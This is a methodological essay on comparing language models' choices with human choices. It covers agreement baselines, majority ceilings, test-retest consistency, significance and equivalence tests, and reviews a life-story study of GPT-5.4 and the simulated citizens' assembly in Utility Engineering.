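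For choices between outcomes, the better default is to compare the model with one person at a time and average the scores. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue for this method whenever the question has no objectively correct answer. In their example, a program always answers "yes" to questions on which 60% of people say yes. Its agreement with a random person is 60%, but its agreement with the majority of a panel approaches 100% as the panel grows. They would also score against individuals when an objective answer exists but mistakes on obvious cases do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones.

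Scoring against majorities instead of individuals can even reverse the order of two models. A hypothetical Model C disagrees with the majority on half of the 95% group and agrees with it everywhere else. It matches individuals 61.25% of the time, compared with 65.0% for Model B. Against the majorities of a very large panel, however, it scores 75%, compared with Model B's 62.5%. Model C does better there because it disagrees with fewer majorities, although the ones it disagrees with are stronger.

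Resnick and colleagues also propose expressing a model's score as a number of people. A model's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest human panel whose combined answer scores higher than the model's. In the four groups, one person scores 65.75% against another person, the majority vote of three scores 68.7%, and the majority vote of five scores 69.8%. If only odd-sized panels are counted, a model that scored 69% would have a rater equivalence of five. Model B's would be one, and no finite panel would beat Model A. Rater equivalence is easier to interpret than a raw percentage, but because it is based on an average, a model could have a high rater equivalence and still reject a few strong majorities.

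Two formal tests build on this comparison between a model and a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator, and the model qualifies as a replacement if it wins against at least half of them. The test suits studies in which the same people judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, so it suits a design where each annotator sees only 20 of 300 pairs. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and tests whether agreement within the panel stays about as high as before. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, about 100 items were often enough, and models passed in roughly half of the setups.

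Passing the test doesn't rule out a disagreement like Model B's, because the test checks only whether a model can replace an annotator without reducing overall agreement. If panels of three people judged the four groups and Model B replaced one person on each panel, average agreement within the panel would fall only from 65.75% to 65.25%.

### When no utility function can reach the ceiling

The majority ceiling applies to any set of answers, including contradictory ones. Fitted utilities put the outcomes in a single order, so they can't reach the ceiling when the majority preferences form a cycle.

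In the earlier example of such a cycle, three people ranked the outcomes x, y, z, then y, z, x, and z, x, y. If a third of the population holds each ranking, every majority is two thirds. A model whose direct answers follow all three majorities agrees with a random person 66.7% of the time, which is the ceiling. A utility function can follow at most two of the majorities, so its highest possible agreement rate is the average of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, or 55.6%. The human-to-human baseline on these pairs is (2/3)² + (1/3)², which is also 55.6%. The best possible utility function therefore only matches the human baseline, while direct answers can exceed it by 11 percentage points.

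*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this point. Majority preferences can be represented by a single score per option if and only if they contain no such cycle, and the paper argues that cycles arise under mild conditions. It is about reward models, which score chatbot replies so that developers can train a language model towards the replies people prefer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) raises a similar objection to these scores.

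The larger a cycle's weakest majority, the more the cycle lowers the best score a utility function can reach, because the function needs to go against only that majority. If the three majorities are 70%, 65% and 52%, the best order matches 48% of judgements instead of 52% on one pair, losing four points there, or 1.3 points averaged over the three. Narrow majorities may well form many cycles without lowering the reachable score much.

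A researcher who compares people's choices with the model's fitted choices can also fit a utility function to the people's choices and count how often it predicts the choices of annotators left out of the fit. This gives a rough estimate of the best score one ranking can achieve, since a statistical fit may not find the best possible order. If the human utility function scores 68% and the majority ceiling is 72%, a model whose utilities score 67% is very close to the estimated limit for one ranking.

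### Asking the same person twice

A low human-to-human baseline means that annotators often give different answers. They may hold firm, opposing preferences, or each person's answers may change from day to day. Test-retest consistency, which is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked again later, helps to distinguish these two causes and serves as a second baseline.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices collected once from each person can't separate these explanations. Three very different populations can all produce an even split.

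| Population | Two different people agree | The same person agrees with themselves | People who would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 100% | none |
| Everyone has a preference but it keeps changing | 50% | 50% | none |
| Everyone is indifferent and picks at random | 50% | 50% | all |

Repeating questions separates the firm camps from the other two populations. Letting people abstain or call a tie identifies those who are indifferent, and the follow-up question about strength can serve much the same purpose.

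Saravanan and colleagues also give an exact relation between the two baselines. Code a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, and imagine asking each person the same question many times. Each person then has an average answer between −1 and +1. Let τ be the variance of these averages across people. If T is test-retest consistency and B is the one-to-one baseline, then

T − B = τ / 2.

Suppose 75% of people choose the kayak over the horse nine times out of ten, and the other 25% choose the horse nine times out of ten. In a single round of questions, 70% of answers are for the kayak (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), so two people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is B. The same person repeats their answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is T. If a kayak answer scores +1 and a horse answer −1, the two groups average +0.8 and −0.8. The variance of these averages across people is 0.48,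 and half of that is the 24-point gap between T and B. Two people disagree 42% of the time. Inconsistency alone would produce 18 of those points, and the other 24 come from lasting differences between people.

These figures change how to interpret a disagreement with the model, such as its preference for the horse. If T is close to B, people have few stable differences, and if both are also near 50%, they have little stable preference for the model's choice to contradict. If T is close to 100% and B is near 50%, people are split into groups with stable, opposing preferences, and the model's choice matches that of one group. If both figures are high, the model's choice contradicts a stable preference that most people share.

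Test-retest consistency also shows how much the model gains from answering 20 times while each person answers once. If each person in the kayak example could also report their most common choice, the split would be 75 to 25 and the baseline would rise from 58% to 62.5%. So 4.5 points of the model's apparent advantage over people would come from reducing the noise in its answers but not in theirs.

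Like the one-to-one baseline, test-retest consistency is not an upper limit. People repeat their own answers 82% of the time, but someone who knew which outcome each person usually chose could predict their next answer 90% of the time. Richie and colleagues make the same point about their simulation, whose two annotators are so alike that they could be one person answering twice.

The main practical difficulty is memory. The relation between T and B assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable preference. Someone who sees the same pair twice within ten minutes may remember the first answer and repeat it, which raises T and exaggerates the lasting differences between people. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used longer gaps. It asked the same people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks, and changed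 only the order of presentation. Longer gaps reduce the effect of memory but give people time to change their minds, and passing moods can also affect the answers.

In the design with 300 annotators, each person would repeat three pairs, for a total of 900 repeat judgements. If people give the same answer 82% of the time, the standard error of the overall rate would be about 1.3 points, or somewhat more because each person contributes three judgements. That is precise enough for a single study-wide figure. But each pair would get only three repeat judgements, so a researcher who wants to know whether people waver on a particular choice, such as a trade between lives in two countries, would need many more people to answer it again.

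## Testing the gap and tracing disagreements

Model B's 65.0% agreement rate and the 65.75% human-to-human baseline are exact because the example specified how the whole population splits on every pair. A real study estimates both figures from a sample, so a model can score above or below the baseline by chance.

### How precise the figures are

If all n judgements are independent, an agreement rate A has a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n) and a 95% confidence interval of ±1.96 standard errors. With 300 independent judgements, Model A's 72.5% has a margin of error of about ±5 points, which is precise enough to place it above a baseline known to be 65.75%. Model B is only 0.75 points from the same baseline, and reducing the margin of error to that size takes about 15,500 judgements. Even a study that large would miss the gap half the time, because its estimate of the gap is as likely to be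 too small as too large. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about 32,000 judgements.

The design with 300 annotators yields 4,200 judgements on the random pairs, but they are not independent. An annotator with unusual views affects the result on every pair they answer. Twenty people answer each pair, so a sample with many easy pairs raises agreement across all their answers. Outcomes also recur, so if the 210 random pairs come from 50 outcomes, each outcome appears in about eight pairs, and one unusual preference about the horse can produce eight disagreements.

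Model B's agreement rate has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points. Model B matches people 95% of the time on some pairs and 35% on others, so a different random sample of pairs could give a noticeably different average. Treating the 4,200 judgements as independent would ignore this variation and give a margin of only ±1.4 points.

A bootstrap handles this dependence by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

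1. Draw 300 annotators from the panel with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 210 pairs with replacement, keeping 70 from each band of utility gap.
3. Collect the judgements that the drawn annotators made on the drawn pairs. If an annotator appears twice and a pair three times, that judgement counts six times.
4. Compute the model's agreement rate, the baseline and the difference between them.
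5. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval for the gap.

When the same annotator appears twice, the two copies always agree, so the baseline should leave out comparisons between them. With 20 answers per pair, including these comparisons would raise the baseline by about 1.7 points, more than twice Model B's shortfall.

Computing the difference within each resample narrows the interval, because an easy pair raises both the model's rate and the baseline. Model B's gap is −0.75 points, give or take about 2.1, and Model A's is +6.75, give or take about 1.1. These approximations allow for the mix of pairs but not for recurring outcomes or annotators with unusual views, so a full bootstrap would probably give wider intervals. To allow for recurring outcomes, the researcher can resample outcomes instead of pairs and weight each pair by the product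 of its two outcomes' draw counts.

*AltRA-Test* resamples pairs and then the answers within each pair, ignoring who gave them, so it works on datasets that omit annotators' identities. When identities are available, resampling annotators, each with all their answers, is safer.

### No significant gap is not equivalence

The model exceeds the baseline if the whole interval lies above zero, and falls short if the whole interval lies below zero. An interval that contains zero doesn't establish whether the model is above or below the baseline, nor does it show that the model matches people. Suppose a model scores 62% on 300 independent judgements, against a known baseline of 65.75%. The interval for the gap runs from −9.2 to +1.7 points, so the gap is not statistically significant, but the model could still be nine points worse than a person.

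To show equivalence, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest gap too small to matter, and then shows that the true gap is smaller, usually with two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. Model B's 90% interval would run from about −2.6 to +1.1 points, so with a margin of three points the study would show that Model B agrees with people about as often as another person does. That conclusion would be correct even though Model B opposes the majority on a quarter of the pairs.

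A non-inferiority test checks only that the model isn't worse than people by more than the margin. *AltRA-Test* uses one because an equivalence test would reject a model for agreeing with people too well. That rejection is appropriate for a survey simulator, which should reproduce people's disagreements, so the paper also offers an equivalence version.

The margin can allow more disagreement from the model than it appears to. By default, *AltRA-Test* lets disagreement within a panel of three rise by 10% when the model replaces one person. In the four groups, two people disagree 34.25% of the time, so the panel's disagreement may rise to about 37.7%. Only two of the panel's three comparisons involve the model, so the model could disagree with people 39.4% of the time and agree 60.6% of the time, about five points below the baseline.

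The paper also recommends using the test only when Krippendorff's alpha among people is at least 0.2, because a model that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. If people choose the two options equally often overall, an alpha of 0.2 corresponds to a human-to-human baseline of 60%. The pairs that split 65 to 35 have a baseline of 54.5%, so a pass on those pairs alone would mean little.

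### The alternative annotator test

The test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the model with one annotator at a time. The paper recommends at least three annotators and finds that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The researcher sets one annotator aside. On each pair, the model's score is the share of the remaining annotators who chose as it did, and the excluded person's score is the share who chose as they did. The higher score earns a point, and a tie earns both a point. Averaging the points over all pairs gives ρ(f) for the model and ρ(h) for the person. The null hypothesis is that

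ρ(f) ≤ ρ(h) − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. If d is the person's point minus the model's on each pair, with mean d̄ and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).

Suppose three annotators judge 100 pairs. The excluded person and the model tie on 72 of them, the person wins 16 and the model wins 12. Then ρ(h) is 0.88, ρ(f) is 0.84, d̄ is 0.04 and s is about 0.53. With ε at 0.1, t is −1.13 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.13, so the model doesn't beat this annotator. With ε at 0.2, t is −3.02 and the p-value is about 0.002, so the model does beat this annotator.

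The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. With three annotators, the limits are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The largest p-value that falls within its own limit counts as a win, and so do all smaller ones. The model passes if it wins against at least two of the three annotators.

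With three annotators and forced choices, d̄ is the excluded person's agreement rate with the other two minus the model's. An ε of 0.1 lets the model trail a person by up to ten percentage points. The paper suggests 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. In its experiments, nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05 and nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3, so the result depends heavily on ε. Model B, which trails by 0.75 points, would usually pass on 200 pairs with ε at 0.1.

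An allowance for cost makes sense when a researcher wants to save money on annotation. There is no obvious reason to include one in a study of whether a model shares people's values, because nobody is replacing the annotators. The paper sets this allowance, ε, to zero when testing whether models outperform people, and a study of values should probably do the same or justify a small margin in advance.

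The paper also reports the average of ρ(f) across annotators as a way to rank models. Since ties count as wins for both sides, a high value doesn't show that the model is better than people. In the example, ρ(f) is 0.84 although the person did slightly better. The paper proves that a model that always gives the panel's majority answer scores a perfect 1, so the measure favors agreement with the majority.

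### Splitting pairs by how divided people are

The tests so far average over pairs on which a model may behave very differently. Elangovan and colleagues show how this affects chance-corrected agreement. For judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 between the human majority and Claude 3 Sonnet's majority, close to the 0.70 between people. On the most divided items, alpha was higher for the model than between people (0.37 versus 0.04), but on unanimous items it was lower (0.83 versus 1.00). Part of this reversal arises because the items were sorted by the same labels used to calculate agreement.

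Their data on preferences between chatbot replies contain a case that this can't explain. When GPT-4 compared replies from Claude and GPT-3.5, it matched the majority on 16 of the 21 items where people were divided, but on only 8 of the 14 where they were unanimous. The samples are too small to establish a pattern, but an overall agreement rate would not have shown the difference.

Testing groups of pairs separately can reveal a problem with far less data than testing the average over all pairs. If the researcher knew which pairs divide people 65 to 35, one human judgement on each of 75 such pairs would be enough to show Model B's problem. Its agreement rate on those pairs would be 35%, give or take 11 points, against a human-to-human baseline of 54.5%.

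In practice, the researcher has to sort the pairs with ten of the 20 answers and measure agreement with the other ten. The sorting will be imperfect, because a pair that splits 65 to 35 in the population often splits 8 to 2 or 5 to 5 among ten people. For the four groups, the expected results are:

| Split among the ten sorting annotators | Share of pairs | Human-to-human baseline | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
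| 10–0 or 9–1 | 35% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| 8–2 or 7–3 | 34% | 60.7% | 58.9% |
| 6–4 or 5–5 | 31% | 53.5% | 47.4% |

Model B's 20-point shortfall has shrunk to six points, which are spread over several kinds of pairs. A more direct way to search for disagreements is to start with the pairs on which at least seven of the ten sorting annotators disagreed with the model. For Model B, these are about 17% of all pairs, and the other ten annotators agree with the model on them 39% of the time. For Model A, they are 5% of all pairs, and the other annotators agree with the model 52% of the time, as expected if most of these apparent majorities arose by chance.

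### Splitting by topic and by annotator group

Sorting by topic works better when a model's unusual preferences concern one subject. If people split 65 to 35 on all 60 value pairs in the design and Model B chose the minority option on each, its gap on that topic would be −19.5 points, plus or minus about four.

Differences between topics can be large even within one task. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, all the models tested on images of skin lesions passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. But a researcher who checks 20 topics at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. The paper advises correcting for all the comparisons together, so five topics with three annotators each would count as 15 tests. Results for topics chosen after seeing the answers need to be confirmed on new pairs.

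Agreement can also vary between groups of people. *AltRA-Test* examined a dataset in which people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, with 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed the test when it used all the annotators. When it used each group separately, only Google's Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

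The paper interprets this as misalignment with that group. The shared failure is suggestive, but failing a non-inferiority test doesn't prove that a model is worse than people. The estimate may be too noisy, and the three failures aren't independent because they all depend on the same people's answers. A confidence interval for the gap in each group would be more informative than a list of passes and failures.

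Each group also needs its own baseline. If older annotators agree with one another 75% of the time and younger ones 60%, a model that matches both groups 65% of the time falls below the older group's baseline and exceeds the younger group's. Two answers per pair from a group are enough for a baseline, but *AltRA-Test* requires three. In a panel with 20 answers per pair, a group that makes up a tenth of the panel supplies only two on average, so the researcher would have to recruit more members of that group to run the test.

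### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Once a model opposes a clear majority on some pairs, the researcher can work through four possible causes.

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Noise | The disagreement disappears when new annotators answer and the researcher repeats the elicitation. |
| Indifference | The model picks each outcome about equally often, or most people say there is "no real difference". |
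| Misread wording | Spelling out what happens under each option changes the model's choice or the majority's. |
| Stable difference in values | The disagreement survives the other checks, and the model correctly predicts what people choose. |

Repeating a question is a good way to detect noise in a model's answers, but it rarely shows that the model has misread the question. Elangovan and colleagues point out that people's errors tend to vary from one round to the next, while a language model's errors tend to be reproducible. A model that reads "You receive $30" as a piece of news will probably do so in all 20 answers, so only rewording the question can reveal the mistake.

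People can also misread a question consistently. If most annotators take "a 2% rise in interest rates" to mean that their own mortgage will cost more, recruiting more of them won't correct the result. Researchers can find such wording cheaply before the main study by running a small pilot in which annotators explain their answers to the pairs they disagree on.

Disagreement over a single pair can have several causes. Some annotators may be indifferent while others hold firm views, and the model may disagree only with the second group. The researcher should therefore report how many disagreements remain after each check instead of attributing all of them to the model's values.

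### Is disagreement between annotators error or information?

Sorting causes in this way treats some human disagreement as noise and some as a real difference of opinion, and researchers disagree about how much is which. Some assume that every item has a correct label which disagreement obscures, so they take the majority's answer, have the annotators discuss their differences, or remove the difficult items. Others hold that no answer to a subjective question is more valid than another, so researchers should keep every answer.

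Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one of them is wrong. Some disagreement about an ambiguous photograph is reasonable. When people judge whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs and experience, so differences between their answers are part of what the study should measure. But inattention and unclear instructions produce errors even in subjective tasks, so Kraus and Kroll reject the view that every answer counts.

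They warn against using ever more detailed rules to force annotators to agree. In one study they describe, researchers classifying violence on television achieved high agreement, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have agreed with.

Disagreement among respondents is hard to preserve. In Kraus and Kroll's own case study, 80 people said "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each of 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21). Kraus and Kroll then scored the answers 1, 2 and 3 and averaged them for each question to decide which of two content filters to use. An average of 2 could mean that everyone said "maybe" or that half said "yes" and half said "no". That ambiguity may not matter when choosing a filter, but it would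 in a study of whether people share a preference.

Choosing between outcomes is mostly a subjective task. A person who prefers a horse to a kayak isn't mistaken, so the majority's choice can't serve as the correct answer for everyone. But people can misreport their own preferences by clicking carelessly or misunderstanding an option. An answer is an error if it differs from what that person would choose on a careful reading, even if it matches the majority. Repeating questions and wording them more clearly can reduce such errors.

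### What to report

Kraus and Kroll cite reviews showing that papers on language technology rarely describe the design of their human evaluations, and that most use no significance test. For readers to interpret an agreement rate between a model and people, a report should state:

- whom the annotators represent, how many there were, how the researchers recruited them, and whom they excluded and why
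- the exact question, instructions and answer options, for both people and the model
- how the researchers chose the pairs, how many pairs and distinct outcomes there were, and any weights used in the average
- the model's version and settings, the number of answers per pair, and whether its choice came from those answers or from the fitted utilities
- how ties and near-even choices counted
- whether the score compares the model with individual people or with a majority, and how many people answered each pair
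- the human-to-human baseline for the same pairs and the same kind of comparison, and the majority ceiling if there were enough annotators to estimate it
- the gap between the model and the baseline, with a confidence interval and a note of whether the bootstrap resampled annotators, pairs or outcomes
- for any claim that the model matches people, the margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the answers
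- results by topic, by how divided people were and by annotator group, with a note of which comparisons the researchers had planned
- where readers can find the individual answers, with names removed, so that they can calculate a different measure

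## What comparisons of model and human choices have found

The life-story study by Abdel Haq and colleagues reports most of what a reader needs to interpret an agreement rate: a human-to-human baseline, the test-retest consistency of both people and the model, and a standard error for each figure. Readers can use these figures to work out how much of GPT-5.4's lead over the baseline comes from answering more consistently than people do.

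### The stories, the respondents and the prompt

Each story describes a fictional person's life in three to five paragraphs and covers their work, family, hobbies, household income, and age and cause of death. In one, Mia Cassopolis plays folk music in a band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. A research assistant wrote the stories by early November 2022, before language models were widely available, and the researchers then edited them.

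The study used 28 basic stories, half about women and half about men. Each pair contained two people of the same sex whose usual incomes differed by at most a factor of five. The researchers randomly varied the age at death from 60 to 90, and income from two thirds to four thirds of the usual figure for the person's occupation. They also added a sentence about hardship at work to one story in a quarter of the pairs, and a sentence about good health to one story in a separately chosen quarter. Because Mia's income and lifespan varied while the rest of her life stayed the same, the choices show how much each of these details counts.

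Abdel Haq and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific in March and April 2025, showed each of them six pairs and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Of the 3,746 people who finished the survey, the researchers kept 3,050. Most of those excluded had spent less than 30 seconds on at least one pair, and the rest had failed checks for AI use. About four weeks later, the researchers invited the remaining respondents to a second survey that repeated one pair from the first, and 2,162 gave usable answers. After weighting the sample to match American adults by age, gender, race, education and income, the researchers had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

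GPT-5.4 received the same pairs in a prompt that followed the human instructions closely. One version required it to answer immediately with a single letter, and the other let it reason first. The human results were not online when the researchers queried the model, so it could not have learned them from published estimates.

The prompt also told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American, so the study tests whether the model can stand in for survey respondents. It doesn't test how the model answers when it isn't asked to play a person, which is what *Utility Engineering* tried to measure.

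### Agreement with one other person

The paper's correlations convert to the following agreement rates.

| Respondent | Agrees with a random person | Standard error | Gives the same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 60.9% | 2.2 points | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66.3% | 0.4 points | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 67.8% | 0.4 points | 93.8% |

GPT-5.4 agrees with human choices more often than another person does, by about 5.5 points when it answers immediately and 7 points when it reasons first. If the errors in the human and model figures are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 1 to 10 points for immediate answers and about 3 to 11 points with reasoning. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

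Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the human baseline. The researchers had 24,612 comparisons between the model and a person, but only 7,126 between two people who saw the same version of the same pair. Those 7,126 comparisons also share respondents, and some respondents carry much more weight than others. This is probably why the standard error is almost four times what 7,126 independent comparisons would give. Querying the model again would barely narrow the interval for the lead, so more people would have to judge the same pairs.

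Few pairs are shared because the random details produced 21,270 different versions, with about one and a half human choices per version. The design suits measuring the effect of income, but it can't show which versions have a clear majority. Like the hypothetical Model B, GPT-5.4 could disagree with most people on some kinds of pairs and still have a high average agreement rate. The human baseline also covers only versions that at least two people saw, while the model's rate covers all versions. Random assignment makes a large difference between the two sets unlikely, but recomputing the model's rate on the shared versions would be an easy check.

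### How much of the lead comes from steadier answers

Two people disagree on 39.1% of the life stories. Based on the relation between test-retest consistency and the human-to-human baseline, 25.5 of those percentage points come from people changing their own answers when asked again, and the other 13.6 come from lasting differences between people.

To separate these effects, Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people sometimes follow a settled preference and otherwise pick at random. If a person picks at random a share ν of the time, the correlation between their answers in the two surveys is (1 − ν)², because the answers are related only when both reflect the settled preference. The observed correlation of 0.489 gives a random share of 30%. The same calculation gives 9% for GPT-5.4 when it answers at once and 6% when it reasons.

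The researchers also assume that the share of people with a settled preference for a given story varies across pairs according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The fitted distribution implies that 80% of people side with the majority on an average pair. Random answers reduce the observed share to 71%, an estimate of the majority ceiling.

With these estimates, we can calculate how often other kinds of respondents would agree with a random person.

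| Respondent | Expected or observed agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person | 60.9% |
| Another person who answers as steadily as GPT-5.4 | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66.3% |
| A respondent as steady as GPT-5.4 whose settled choice is always the majority's | 68.9% |
| A perfectly steady respondent who always sides with the majority | 70.7% |

Steadier answers alone would raise agreement from 60.9% to 64.2%, about three fifths of GPT-5.4's lead when it answers without reasoning first. By the same calculation, steadier answers account for about half of the lead when the model does reason first. The rest of the lead arises because the model picks the more popular life more often than a typical person does.

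This second part also reflects lower variability, since one model replaces many people with different tastes. Under the paper's assumptions, a respondent as consistent as GPT-5.4 would still need its settled choice to agree with the majority's on 79% of pairs to match the baseline.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference on 86% of pairs when it answers at once and 92% when it reasons. Their statistical model assumes that when the inference fails, GPT-5.4 chooses at random, which is still right half the time. Its settled choice therefore matches the majority's on about 93% and 96% of pairs, with a standard error of about six points. They can't rule out that GPT-5.4 always infers the majority's preference correctly.

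These percentages depend on the beta distribution. If people were instead divided in the same proportion on every pair, the same correlations would imply that GPT-5.4's settled choice matched the majority's on 88% of pairs when it answered at once and 91% when it reasoned. Both calculations also assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the size of the majority. If its mistakes were mostly on nearly even pairs, it would have to make more of them to produce the same agreement rate. The data support the claim that GPT-5.4 usually picks the more popular life, but they don't establish exactly how often.

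### What the choices imply about income and longevity

Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated the trade-offs a respondent would make, which agreement rates don't show. They fitted a regression that predicts each choice from the differences between the two stories in income, longevity, hardship, health and year of birth. The regression includes a separate term for each basic story to account for everything the random changes don't affect, such as Mia's music and her family.

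When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its choices responded 1.27 times as strongly to income as people's did, and 1.84 times as strongly to longevity. Fewer random answers would by themselves make every response about 1.3 times as strong, so the ratio of the longevity response to the income response is a fairer comparison. By that ratio, the model valued longevity, in units of income, 44% more highly than people did when it answered without reasoning, and 126% more highly when it reasoned first.

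If people valued a longer life as much as a 10% higher income, GPT-5.4 would value it as much as a 15% higher income when answering immediately and a 24% higher income after reasoning.

The 44% difference is not statistically significant, and Abdel Haq and colleagues treat it as consistent with equal valuations. But its 95% interval runs from about −2% to +91%, so the data are also consistent with a model that values longevity almost twice as highly as people do. For hardship at work, the model's valuation was 32% lower than people's when it answered immediately and 75% higher when it reasoned, and both intervals include zero. The human estimates for good health and year of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

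The comparison of whole stories is more reassuring. The researchers expressed the value of each basic story in units of income and plotted the model's values against people's. A slope of 1 means that the model's values are as far apart as people's. The slope was 1.00 (standard error 0.21) when the model answered immediately and 1.28 (standard error 0.28) when it reasoned first. The comparison used only 28 stories, but they covered marriages, careers and communities, which the researchers could not have varied one at a time.

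Reasoning therefore brought GPT-5.4's choices closer to people's but moved its valuation of longevity further from theirs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning directs the model to the most striking features of a story, whereas trading years against dollars may depend more on intuition. Putting too much weight on longevity might also reduce agreement only slightly, because most people prefer the longer life anyway when the other differences are small.

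The same split appears across OpenAI's other models, which the researchers tested on the same pairs.

| Model | Agrees with a random person | Gives the same answer when asked again | Value of longevity compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 67.8% | 93.8% | 126% higher |
| o3 | 67.8% | 89.4% | 42% higher |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | 93.2% | 31% lower |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66.3% | 91.6% | 44% higher |
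| o4-mini | 64.8% | 80.9% | 21% higher |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 79.8% | 5% lower |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% | 89.1% | 51% lower |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.0% | 90.2% | 72% lower |

Every model agreed with people more often than the human-to-human baseline of 60.9%, although GPT-4o mini's lead was smaller than the baseline's standard error. GPT-4o mini also valued longevity 72% less than people did, with a standard error of five points. A model can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with one another while trading years of life for income at a very different rate. GPT-4o, one of the two least steady models, came closest to people's valuation of longevity.

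### Robustness and limits

Before the main study, the researchers tested how much the presentation of the options affected GPT-4o's choices by reversing the order of the stories in 2,500 pairs and trying four kinds of labels. With the labels A and B, GPT-4o showed little overall lean towards either position. But reversing the order changed the probability of choosing a given story by about 11 points when the model was fairly sure of its choice and by about 28 when it was unsure.

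When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it favoured the story in the opposite position from the one people favoured, and about five times as strongly as they did. The order of the stories was random and the regression adjusts for it, so this bias shouldn't distort the valuations much. But it probably lowers the agreement rate, because each of the model's choices comes from a single order. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, might bring GPT-5.4 closer to the ceiling.

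Even after weighting, people over 52 make up only 35% of the sample, compared with 42% of American adults. Before weighting, they made up 23%. All the models came from one company, so the results may not apply to models trained differently.

The stories make agreement between models and people likely, because nearly everyone would prefer a longer and richer life if nothing else changed, and human writing is full of opinions about marriage, work and early death. The pairs don't include lives in different countries, government policies or the interests of AI systems, on which *Utility Engineering* reported its most worrying results, so high agreement about Mia's life is weak evidence of agreement on any of those subjects.

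Agreement also can't reveal an error that people and the model share. If both give too little weight to years spent in poor health, for example, the model will predict people's choices well without showing what is good for them. Abdel Haq and colleagues propose studying decisions with a known best answer that people often get wrong, to see whether the model makes the same mistake.

The researchers also tested whether the model could predict a particular person better when given more information about them. They added the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children to the prompt, and then the answers to eight questions about attitudes to risk, money, pain and long life.

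| Information about the respondent | Agreement when answering at once | Agreement after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Age, gender, marital status, children | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| The same, plus eight attitudes | 67.8% | 66.6% |

This information changed the model's choices more than asking again did, but it did little to bring them closer to the choices of the person described. Any study that simulates human respondents by giving a language model a demographic profile could have the same problem.

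### The simulated citizens in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to replace the preferences of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who discuss a public question. Instead of recruiting people, they had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, play six citizens on each question. The citizens' profiles came from US census data and included age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state.

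The census data contain no party affiliation, so the researchers randomly assigned each simulated citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans. A citizen from Wyoming was therefore as likely to be a Democrat as one from Massachusetts, and there were no independents. The prompt told the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans, which may have made the Republicans more partisan than the Democrats. The citizens voted separately, without the discussion that is much of a real assembly's purpose.

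The researchers built 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,196 of them and tested it on the other 2,550. The model chose the same outcome as the majority of the six citizens on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% after.

Neither version of the paper reports how often the citizens agreed with one another, and the meaning of the two percentages depends heavily on that rate. The following table shows what to expect if the simulated citizens split in the same proportion on every question, excluding questions on which the six votes tied.

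| | Citizens split 95 to 5 | Citizens split 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Two citizens agree | 90.5% | 58.0% |
| Another citizen matches the majority of the six | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| The best possible model matches the majority of the six | almost 100% | 91.4% |

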